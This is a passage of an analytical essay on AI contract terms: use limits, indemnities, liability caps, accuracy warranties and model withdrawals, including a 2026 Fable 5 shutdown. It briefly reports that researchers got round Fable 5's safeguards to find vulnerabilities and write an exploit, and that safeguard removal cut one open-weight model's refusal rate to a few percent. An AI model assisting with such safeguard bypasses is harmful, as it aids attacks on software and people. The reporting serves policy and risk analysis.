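Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once. The San Francisco court also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech argument and found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after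 deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals.

In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On November 18, the administration urged the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

A guarantee might have addressed part of the government's case. If the department's real fear was a refusal or an unwanted update in the middle of an operation, Anthropic could have promised to leave a tested version unchanged and to settle disputes about permitted uses beforehand. Those promises would not have addressed the objection to having use limits at all. Money could not easily have settled the matter either, because the limits protect people outside the contract, such as Americans a government might watch.

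This case doesn't show that deployers in general reject use limits. By Anthropic's account, other customers' complaints to it about retention concerned monitoring, storage and review. Few other buyers have the Pentagon's reasons for wanting complete control of a tool, and none can ban a supplier from other companies' work. A hospital group that disliked a use limit could only try to negotiate or buy something else.

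The designation also harmed deployers that had no dispute with Anthropic. A contractor that had built Claude into a product for the military had to remove it from that product or risk breaching its contract. Anthropic's safety policy had exposed the contractor to a loss it could not prevent or easily foresee. Such a contractor might reasonably ask for help paying to switch models, or at least for the right to end its contract with Anthropic without penalty.

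### Open-weight models as the alternative

A deployer that dislikes a developer's terms may be able to download an open-weight model instead. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that others can run and modify their own copies. The developer cannot read the traffic of a copy on somebody else's machines or switch that copy off. A hospital group that runs its own copy therefore keeps its own logs and needs no promise of continued access. It also has to do its own testing and maintenance, and it will probably have to cover the costs of an accident alone.

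Many US companies are making this choice, mostly with Chinese models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites estimates that Chinese models handle about 60% of the text that US companies process through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Companies that use a marketplace are probably more willing than most to change models, so the share across all businesses may well be lower. But OpenRouter's figures leave out the copies of models that companies run themselves.

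In November 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into companies' use of Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that cost, customization and performance close to that of the leading models were driving adoption. They examined three companies, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes in detail how each uses the models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own flagship model on one from Moonshot AI.

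These examples show adoption, but not all of them show a company switching from a closed model. Thomson Reuters is a clearer case. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was moving document-review tasks from Claude to a model it had adapted from Qwen. Its chief technology officer argued that a specialised model can do the work at lower cost.

Price is an obvious motive. The committees found that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the fragment of text by which providers charge. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that this comparison covers models used through an API and excludes the cost of running a model on private machines. All three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of closed models with the "full flexibility" of open ones.

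Nobody in these accounts gives a developer's safety terms as the reason for leaving. The timing also suggests that those terms weren't the main cause. Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap" by October 2025, about eight months before Anthropic's retention rule, and the rule covered only a few new models. Still, a company under investigation by Congress would be unlikely to say that it wanted fewer safeguards. Flexibility could also include freedom from use limits or outside logging, although the examples in the committees' report mostly concern adapting models to a company's own data. On this evidence, safety terms are at most a secondary motive.

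Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to ignore safety whenever doing so saves money. DoorDash's precautions don't fit this prediction well. The company told the committees that it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files for tampering and uses several overlapping safeguards. It will evidently spend money on safety to protect its own systems, but it may not spend as much to protect strangers.

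Even if safety terms drive few companies away, developers can ask only so much of companies that could switch to an open-weight model. Suppose the hospital group pays $200,000 a year for a closed model and could run an open-weight one for $100,000, including computing and staff. If the closed model's better results are worth $130,000 a year to the group, it gains $30,000 a year by staying. The developer could then insist on nurse review with liability capped at a year's fees. The group would be $8,400 a year worse off than with no reviews, but it would still stay. If a better open-weight model cut the gain from staying to $5,000 a year, the group would leave unless the developer added at least $3,400 a year in rebates or guarantees.

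The time it takes to switch models gives the developer some extra bargaining power, though perhaps not much. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A hospital would probably need longer, since it would have to test a new triage model before using it with patients.

A developer that asks too much of its customers may also make the public less safe, because a customer that leaves a closed model over a logging rule may switch to one whose safeguards it can remove and whose misuse no developer can see. According to the committees' report, researchers cut the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

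Open-weight models also carry political risks. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, had bought Cursor in August, so politics may not be the only reason. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen want Congress to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. If such a ban covered hospitals and no comparable American open-weight model were available, the hospital group would lose much of its bargaining power, and closed-model developers could demand more and offer less.

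## Warranties, indemnities and liability caps

A hospital group with little bargaining power will probably sign the developer's standard contract, in which the main financial protection for customers is an indemnity against intellectual property claims.

### An indemnity claim from start to finish

Suppose the assistant also writes advice sheets for discharged patients, and a medical publisher sues the hospital group because one sheet reproduces a textbook page. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the group must notify Anthropic promptly, though late notice releases Anthropic from its obligations only if the delay seriously damages the defence. Anthropic then chooses the lawyers, decides the strategy and negotiates any settlement, and the group must cooperate. The group can refuse a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing duty, such as checking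 every future sheet against the publisher's catalogue. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has a similar procedure and also lets the customer take part with its own lawyers, at its own expense.

The indemnity covers only paid use that complied with the contract. Anthropic doesn't pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs, from changes the customer made to the output, or from combining the service with other companies' technology. The indemnity also excludes trademark claims and any use that the customer should have known was infringing. If a nurse pasted the textbook page into the prompt and asked for a simpler version, the group itself would probably have to pay. The exclusion for combinations looks more worrying because the assistant always works with the hospital's record system, but the words "to the extent" should help the group, since the record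 system contributed nothing to the copying.

If the two sides disagree about an exclusion, they have 45 days to settle it informally before either can take it to binding arbitration. The group might have to defend itself against the publisher in the meantime.

If the publisher wins, Anthropic pays the judgment, but not the group's costs of withdrawing the sheets. Under OpenAI's contract, if OpenAI expects an infringement claim, it will also buy a licence or change the service. If neither is commercially practicable, it may end the contract and refund prepaid fees, so a deployer could lose the model even with full cover for the lawsuit.

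The liability cap doesn't apply to a copyright claim because both companies exempt indemnities from it. The developer would therefore have to pay a $3 million judgment in full, even for a customer that pays $200,000 a year.

If the family of the patient with the missed heart attack sues, neither company's indemnity will help. The group would have to show that the developer broke some other promise, and the contracts contain few. Anthropic warrants little more than its authority to sign, supplies the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty of accuracy. Even if the group proved a breach, it could recover no more than the previous 12 months' fees, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost revenue or the cost of a substitute. In the decision rule from the hospital example, K would stay at $200,000, but q would fall from 0.8 to nearly zero.

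OpenAI's documentation warranty is also unlikely to help with triage, because the company's current service terms describe its services as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's liability cap has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, although the law may override either cap in some cases.

### What the customer owes the developer

Customers also give indemnities, which developers use to enforce safety commitments. Anthropic's customers must cover, also without a cap, third-party claims against Anthropic that relate to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. That policy requires a qualified person to review triage decisions, so a hospital that skips the reviews could have to reimburse Anthropic for whatever a patient's family wins from the company.

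This threat can secure a commitment that a capped guarantee could not. In the hospital example, the reviews cost $60,000 a year and save the group only $50,000. Suppose each accident also leads to a $500,000 award against the developer, which the group must reimburse if it skipped the reviews. The group's average yearly loss without reviews rises from $100,000 to $110,000, while its loss with reviews stays at $50,000. The reviews now save $60,000 a year, exactly what they cost, and a larger award would make them clearly worthwhile. The developer has secured the commitment without offering anything for it, and the group is $10,000 a year worse off. A start-up that an accident would bankrupt anyway has no reason to respond to the threat.

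A broader indemnity gives a weaker incentive. OpenAI's customers must cover any third-party claim related to their own applications, whether or not they kept their commitments. Under those terms, the group would owe the $500,000 after every accident, with or without reviews, so the reviews would save it only $55,000 a year, which is still less than they cost. A customer that breaks OpenAI's use restrictions, which forbid bypassing safety measures, also loses its protection against claims for indirect damages, though the overall cap still applies.

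Google's contract for US government buyers, distributed by Carahsoft, requires customers to defend Google against claims arising from use that breaks its restrictions. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google extended its general restrictions to AI agents in October 2026 and banned their use for high-risk activities. As AI systems act more on their own, deployers may have to indemnify providers against more kinds of claims.

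### Copyright cover in exchange for filters

By the end of 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and several other suppliers had promised to protect customers against intellectual property claims over AI output. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes Anthropic making the same promise. Google offered two indemnities. One covers training data, because customers wanted explicit reassurance about the data behind Google's models, according to Google executives Suggs and Venables (2023) in *Shared fate*. The other covers output, but only for customers who don't try to infringe and who use tools such as source citations.

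The conditions have since become more detailed. OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026, withdraw the output indemnity if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. The Google clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* likewise excludes customers who disable filters or citations, or who keep using output after the rights holder has complained. Google Cloud's list of covered services includes only generally available versions of Google's own foundation models, so a hospital that uses another company's model through Google would need to get cover elsewhere.

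The general caps are much the same. The January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas. An automated report by SaaSGuard (2026) quotes an equivalent cap from Google Cloud's terms, though the report is weaker evidence than the contract itself. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes Google's 2023 warning to Workspace customers that output may be inaccurate.

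| Supplier | Indemnity | Main conditions | Promise about accuracy | General cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over training data and output | Paid use that complies with the contract and usage policy | None | 12 months' fees, indemnities exempt |
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over the service and output | Relevant filters and safety features in use | None, but the service must match its documentation | 12 months' fees, indemnities exempt |
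| Google | Intellectual property claims over training data and output | Filters and citations left on; listed services only | None in the 2023 Workspace terms | 12 months' fees, according to SaaSGuard |
| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims over output | Anti-infringement instruction, tests and filters, with proof | Outside the copyright commitment | Outside the copyright commitment |

None of these indemnities covers discrimination or physical injury. But Microsoft, OpenAI and Google already exchange a guarantee for a safety commitment by making cover conditional on the use of filters.

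Microsoft's version is the most elaborate. A customer that generates code may set the filter to label copied code instead of blocking it, but must then obey any licence that the filter cites. Customers may also let output reach users before the filter has finished checking it, but they lose cover only for text that the filter flags afterwards. Microsoft sets no such conditions for its Copilot assistants with fixed safety systems, presumably because customers cannot switch those systems off.

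In return for its promise about copyright, Microsoft requires customers to use a filter against attempts to get around the model's restrictions. The filter is useful against many kinds of misuse besides copying, so Microsoft also gets some general safety from the exchange.

The exchange was workable for copyright for two reasons that may not apply to other harms. First, unlike nurse review, leaving a filter on is cheap and easy to prove, so a modest guarantee is enough to persuade a deployer to do it. Second, developers choose their own training data, which is a main source of the copyright risk, whereas injuries at a triage desk depend partly on the nurses.

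However, the copyright promise exposes developers to correlated losses, which make guarantees dangerous. One adverse ruling about a model's training data could lead to claims against all its customers. Developers made the promise anyway, perhaps because they expected rights holders to sue them first regardless, or because they thought customers would not buy without it.

### How common these terms are

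The best-known figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that reviews and certifies contracts. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack, March 2025), an article for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for software as a service (SaaS), software that customers use online by subscription.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
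|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer against intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Lets the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

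The article credits TermScout with providing access to data from thousands of IT agreements, but it doesn't say how many were AI contracts, and the number may have been very small. If all six percentages for AI vendors have the same base, the smallest sample that could produce them is 24 contracts. In a random sample of that size, a result of 17% would be consistent with a true figure between about 7% and 36%. The gap in documentation warranties would probably still be too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between 88% and 81% would not.

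Xira lists Mack as chief executive of TermScout, which has a commercial interest in showing that contracts need checking. But TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* acknowledges the limits of the data, explaining that the company does not rate AI clauses because the benchmarks for them are still developing.

The 33% figure seems low, given that all four large suppliers offer an intellectual property indemnity. This is probably because the sample included many smaller companies that build products on other firms' models. A clinic that buys a triage assistant from a start-up may therefore get less protection than the start-up gets from the model's developer.

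Lawyers have described the market since then without giving new percentages. The National Law Review reported in 2026 that vendors were increasingly excluding AI functions from their documentation warranties. This is consistent with the stronger accuracy terms Morgan Lewis was seeing if standard terms are weakening while large buyers negotiate better ones.

### Whom claimants sue, and who pays

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the claimant sued the deployer. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, and the airline refused the refund.

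A tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot misstated a policy. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for its website, including the chatbot, and that stating the policy correctly elsewhere on the site was no defence.

If a deployer in Air Canada's position had bought its model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard terms, it would have no indemnity for such a claim. It would also struggle to sue for breach, because it had accepted that output might be wrong. One refund is trivial for an airline, and arbitrating over it would cost more than the fare. But a chatbot can give thousands of customers the same wrong answer, and the refunds could then exceed what the deployer pays for the model in a year.

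In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued the supplier of software that employers use to screen candidates. According to a commentary on Mondaq, they alleged that Workday's tools discriminated by age, race, sex and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer. The federal court found it plausible that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had delegated screening and recommendations to its tools. It allowed the applicants to pursue disparate impact claims, which allege that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

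In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 across the country to pursue age claims together. In June 2026 it again allowed large parts of an amended case to continue, and it denied Workday's request for an immediate appeal on an age-discrimination issue. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminated.

If a customer has indemnified a vendor against claims over the customer's use of the product, a vendor that is sued may be able to recover its losses from the customer. Employers can also be sued directly. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of a company that pays $100,000 a year for a screening tool, with the vendor's liability capped at 12 months' fees. A discrimination claim could lead to defence costs, an official inquiry and claims from many applicants, and the company would have to pay most of the costs itself.

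### Terms now under negotiation

Contract drafts written for customers contain the broadest vendor guarantees. A template addendum in Business Law Today (2024) requires the vendor to warrant its system's performance, accuracy and compliance with the law, and to indemnify the customer for other liabilities that the system creates. Barnes Law advises suppliers against any absolute promise of accuracy and recommends warranting only what they can control and verify, such as agreed specifications, completed tests and security measures.

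A warranty tied to documentation lies between these positions, but its value depends on what the documentation promises. The hospital could check the assistant's performance against a specification that set a maximum error rate for patients with chest pain, but a manual that describes the assistant as "designed to support triage" commits the developer to almost nothing.

TermScout's *The New Due Diligence* describes a liability cap of one to two times annual fees as reasonable for a $50,000 software contract, two to three times for a $500,000 contract, and three to five times for contracts of $5 million or more. The hospital group, which pays $200,000 a year, needed a cap of at least $1.25 million to justify the reviews. That is more than six times its annual fees, which is above the range for even the largest contracts.

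A higher cap for named harms may therefore be easier to obtain than a higher cap for everything. The Mondaq commentary suggests basing the cap on the harm that the customer's use could foreseeably cause, rather than on the subscription price. A developer could then offer the homework app an ordinary cap and charge the triage desk more for a much higher cap for bodily injury.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, published in September 2026, proposes that each party be liable for what it controls. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the specification and testing properly, and the customer for its own data, modifications and uses outside the agreed purpose. The vendor's first duty for ordinary defects would be to correct them, and its liability for them would stay under the general cap. Higher caps could apply to risks such as data protection and regulatory violations. The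 firm's examples don't include bodily injury, so a hospital would have to ask for a higher cap to cover it.

The vendor would also not be liable when a claim results from the customer's failure to perform an agreed safeguard, such as human review. This extends the copyright bargain to other harms, on better terms for the deployer. Microsoft's commitment requires the customer to prove that it met every requirement, whereas under the law firm's wording a missed review would matter only if it led to the claim. A hospital that skipped one patient's review would still be covered for an unrelated accident. This raises q in the decision rule.

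The firm is writing mainly about vendors that use AI to do work for a client, such as writing software. It acknowledges that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, the kind most deployers get when they rent a model. The proposal is also harder to apply when both parties control part of the cause. In the example of the notes in two languages, the developer controls the model's weakness and the hospital decides which patients it uses the assistant for. A contract could make the developer responsible until it warns the hospital about the defect, and the hospital responsible from then on.

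### Whether a developer can warrant probabilistic output

Vendors argue that they cannot promise accuracy because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, and any of them may be wrong. Morgan Lewis reports a related argument that unlimited liability for AI errors can be out of proportion to the fee and would make the vendor an insurer of decisions it doesn't control.

These are good reasons not to warrant every triage ranking, but a developer can still warrant that errors will be rare. Suppose it warrants that the assistant will rank no more than 2% of urgent patients too low. After each update, and at least once a year, the two sides draw 1,000 urgent cases at random from the hospital's records. Senior nurses grade the cases without seeing the assistant's rankings.

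A model with a true error rate of 2% should make about 20 errors in a sample of 1,000 answers, though chance could produce a few more. If the contract treats 29 or more errors as a breach, that model will fail about 3% of the time, while a model with a 4% error rate will fail about 97% of the time. A developer can therefore offer the warranty even though individual answers vary randomly. If it knows its model's error rate, it can calculate in advance how often it would have to pay.

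Such a warranty can also signal quality much better than a promise to pay after accidents. If a developer owes a $50,000 credit for each failed test, it would pay an average of about $1,500 per test for the better model and $48,500 for the worse one, about 32 times as much. In the earlier example, the accident guarantee cost the worse developer only three times as much as the better one.

A developer could meet the 2% limit by making the assistant rank almost everyone as urgent, so the contract also needs a limit on how many patients it ranks too high. Because nurses disagree about triage, the parties would also need a rule for disputed cases. The error rate will change if the hospital retrains the model or starts to receive different patients. A developer could reasonably limit its promise to the version and mix of patients that the parties tested, perhaps with a separate rate for notes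 in two languages.

The vendors' argument is stronger for rare disasters. Ranking errors are common enough to be counted in one hospital group's records, but no practical test before the sale could measure the yearly rate of disasters precisely enough to support a warranty.

The remedies Mack suggests for a missed target, retraining the model or giving service credits, would not compensate an injured patient. If the hospital group sees 10,000 urgent patients a year, an assistant that meets the 2% limit may still rank 200 of them too low. Nurses should catch most of those errors. If they miss one and the patient dies, the developer has not broken its promise, and the hospital group must pay the claim itself unless it has also negotiated an indemnity for injuries or bought insurance.

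## Continued service when a model is withdrawn for safety

An accuracy warranty is only useful while the model is running. In the earlier example, a shutdown of the triage assistant costs the hospital group $2 million. Suppliers of online services often sign a service-level agreement (SLA), which promises that the service will work for a certain share of the time, called uptime, and compensates the customer if it doesn't. If such a promise covered safety withdrawals, a developer would have to pay customers when it withdrew a dangerous model, and would save money by leaving it on. Without any promise, the developer can withdraw the model freely, but the hospital group bears the whole loss.

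### Proposals from 2023

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out most of the current ideas for dealing with this conflict. They define a deployment correction as any restriction a developer places on a model after release, from banning a single user to taking the model off the market. They recommend a contract clause that expressly allows such corrections, so that a developer doesn't breach its contracts by making one.

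Contracts should also require a fallback wherever an interruption could seriously harm people. The fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. At the triage desk it would probably be nurses, who would need regular practice at sorting patients without the assistant. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that customers may neglect their backup systems whatever the contract requires, and that in some fields it would be safer to rely less on the model.

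Another proposal is priority access, in which the developer keeps a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, who can keep using the model when others lose it. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, unknown people misuse a model, and the developer limits how many requests everyone except the listed customers can send. In another, attackers might break into the listed customers' accounts, so the developer shuts those customers out too. In a third, the model itself misbehaves, and the listed customers keep getting irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests. These scenarios suggest that priority access would help a hospital if the danger came from other users, but that the hospital would be safer without the model if the model itself were faulty.

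The developer would also tell safety-critical customers about a withdrawal first and discuss replacements with them. Ordinary subscribers might get only an email and a public announcement. Individual subscribers could be compensated with credits, while commercial customers could be paid for business losses. O'Brien and colleagues also want exceptions to promises about uptime and repair times, because a developer that faces penalties for breaking them may put a dangerous model back into service too soon.

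They mention a mutual insurance fund only in a footnote. Shipowners insure one another through protection and indemnity clubs, which pool their members' large losses. AI companies could form a similar club to cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model, with rules on membership and payment to prevent free riding.

Since then, the ideas that protect developers have spread the most. Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to suspend service on several grounds. *The AI vendor shutdown problem*, a July 2026 Terms.Law commentary by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov, notes that most service-level agreements exclude downtime caused by law or government order. Tokmakov advises customers to negotiate for substitute models and exit rights, which suggests that these are not yet standard. Nobody appears to have set up the mutual fund.

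### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

The largest test of these arrangements so far came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. According to the National Law Review, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

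Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The method made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the shutdown removed very little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern that could be used to check it.

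On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. This resembled priority access, except that the government, not the developer, decided who qualified. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

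Anthropic added a new classifier to the restored service. This automated filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is a kind of agreed fallback for single requests. But even this small change meant that a software company that had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July.

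The shutdown probably did little damage to businesses. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most companies had not yet built anything important on a model that was three days old. The same was true of two earlier cases that O'Brien and colleagues mention: Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours because of offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model, after three days because it made things up. None of these cases shows how much harm it would do to withdraw a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year, or whether a developer would be willing to do it.

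### What customers were owed and what they received

Anthropic probably owed its business customers nothing for the interruption. ConductAtlas, which archived Anthropic's terms on May 11, a month before the shutdown, labels the suspension clause "Service Suspension Without Liability". As quoted there, the clause applies if Anthropic reasonably believes that there is a risk to its services, that the customer has broken certain rules, or that the law prohibits supplying the customer.

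The directive barred foreign nationals, so a customer could still have argued that the law did not plainly prohibit supplying a hospital whose staff were all US citizens. But few hospitals could show this for everyone with access to the system, and winning the case would have been worth little because, as with the missed heart attack, the terms exclude indirect losses, including the cost of a substitute.

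API customers paid for Fable 5 by the token, so they at least paid nothing while it was off. Anthropic's public statements apologised for the disruption and thanked users for their patience, but did not mention compensation.

MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that most paid plans would include Fable 5 until June 22, so the shutdown took away about ten of the fourteen days subscribers had been promised. Under Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, payments are non-refundable unless the consumer terms or the law provide otherwise.

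Anthropic offered some money back. According to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based partly on Reddit posts, people who had bought or upgraded a plan between June 9 and June 14 could ask for a prorated refund, so a subscriber who had joined in May and never upgraded did not qualify. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, gives June 20 as the deadline for cancelling. VTC News also reported that some Americans who cancelled in time had still received nothing. Customers in the European Union did better, because EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel a digital service without a reason.

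After the model came back, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic first planned to end this on July 7, then extended it to July 12 after complaints. The final extension ran to July 19. Subscribers got more days of access than they had lost, though with a limit on use, mostly because of public pressure and competition rather than a right in their contract.

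Tokmakov argues that the right to substitute a comparable model was the most valuable contract term of the episode, because companies that had it kept operating. Tokmakov names no such companies, but the argument is plausible, since Opus 4.8 was available the whole time. The right to switch doesn't make switching safe, however. The National Law Review advises companies to check first whether their own policies, promises to customers, data restrictions or sector rules require a new review. A hospital, for example, would have to test Opus 4.8 on triage notes before nurses could rely on it, and would save time by doing so before its usual model was withdrawn.

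### Government orders and developers' own decisions

A developer that discovers a danger on its own can decide whether, when and how widely to withdraw the model. It has much less choice under a government order, and contracts often treat the two cases differently.

Developers can try to excuse an ordered shutdown under a force majeure clause, which releases a party from its obligations when specified outside events prevent it from meeting them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that in the United States this defence exists only if the contract provides for it. Otherwise the developer must rely on general doctrines such as impossibility. The law firm Fasken (2025) says a common-law rule may excuse a party if performance has become radically different from what it promised, but considers this much less predictable than a well-drafted clause. Many clauses list wars and earthquakes but not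 government action, so Tokmakov advises suppliers to add it.

Force majeure is poorly suited to a withdrawal that the developer chooses. Anthropic's suspension clause may not clearly cover such a withdrawal either. It refers to a risk to the services, but a model that helps people make weapons is mainly a risk to the public. Anthropic might have to rely on other terms to withdraw such a model without breaking its contracts. O'Brien and colleagues' explicit clause would remove this doubt.

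If a contract excuses a developer for withdrawing a model under a government order but makes it pay for withdrawing one voluntarily, a developer that finds a flaw may prefer to wait until the government finds it too.

The triage desk loses its assistant in either case. As a compromise, Tokmakov proposes excusing the supplier from damages for a legally required shutdown, but letting the customer leave with a prorated refund if the service is down for more than an agreed number of days, whatever the cause. Fees would stop after a set period. The contract would also describe the service by what it does, such as classifying patients to a stated standard, so that the supplier owes a comparable replacement if one model becomes unavailable. A start-up that resells the assistant to clinics should promise them no more than the developer owes it, or it will have to cover the difference itself.

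Deployers can reasonably ask for more when the withdrawal is the developer's own choice. The developer can usually warn safety-critical customers, whereas under a government order the law may forbid it to, as Forrester notes. It can also explain in advance what would make it act. After the June shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores four things:

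- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

So far, Anthropic has proposed to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe class. If a contract tied withdrawals to scores on such a scale, the hospital group would know better what it was agreeing to, though the contract would not bind a government.

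### Updates, pinned versions and retirement

Most changes to a model are not emergencies. A deployer that wants stable behaviour can pin a version, where the developer allows it, by naming the exact release its software uses. It can also use an alias, which always points to the newest release. Pinning protects the hospital group from updates that the developer makes without telling customers, but it ties the triage desk to a release that the developer may withdraw. With an alias, the assistant keeps working, but possibly on a model that nobody at the hospital has tested. The National Law Review warned that the June order might matter especially to companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model, since they could have started using Fable 5 without deciding to. Forrester advises companies to list every process that names a single model and to test replacements before they need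 them.

Mondaq's *A Pragmatic Guide for Customers and Suppliers* says that contracts that last tend to let the supplier change the model without asking. Under these contracts, the supplier must give notice of changes that materially affect functions, security or output, and must not make any of the three materially worse. It also provides limited support for old versions. OpenAI's contractual duty to give notice covers part of this.

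It is hard to know which changes are material. An update might improve a model's average accuracy but make it worse with notes in two languages, and the developer might not notice. The hospital group could find out by repeating the test on 1,000 urgent cases, as long as the old version stayed available until the results were in.

A promise not to make the service worse can also discourage safety improvements. Fable 5's new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often, and a software company could reasonably say this makes the service worse. The promise needs an exception for safety changes, preferably one that still requires notice and lets customers leave if the change ruins their product.

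When a developer retires an old model for commercial reasons, it can plan the date in advance, so there is no safety reason to excuse it from giving notice. The notice period should be as long as the customer needs to switch models. DoorDash thought replacing an embedded model could take up to six months. If the hospital group needed that long but its contract gave 60 days' notice, it would have no tested assistant for about four months. The hospital group could ask for a longer notice period, or the right to pay to keep the old version running.

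Developers can also end access by changing the price. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 access plans change from July 20*, subscribers on the cheaper plans had to pay API prices for Fable 5 from that date and received a one-time $100 credit. Anthropic still offers the model, along with its successors 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic had more choice over this change than over the June shutdown, but it compensated these subscribers more consistently than those who lost access in June.

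### Three ways to pay for the same outage

Suppose a developer has 100 customers like the hospital group. Each pays $200,000 a year and would lose $2 million if the model were off for 20 days. The developer finds a flaw that takes 20 days to fix. Leaving the model on in the meantime carries a 2% chance of a disaster that does $20 billion of harm, of which the developer would have to pay only $500 million. Withdrawing the model would cost the developer $4 million in repairs and lost sales, before any compensation.

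Withdrawing the model is better for society as a whole, because leaving it in service does $400 million of harm on average, while withdrawing it costs the developer and its customers $204 million. But the developer's own average loss from leaving it in service is $10 million, so it will withdraw the model only if doing so costs it less than that.

Under a full carve-out, the developer pays its customers nothing. It compares $4 million with $10 million and withdraws the model. The hospital group loses $2 million.

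Under fixed credits, it pays a set amount for an outage whatever the cause. *Commercial Technology Law* gives the formula used by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, whose business customers can claim only these credits when it misses its promise of 100% uptime:

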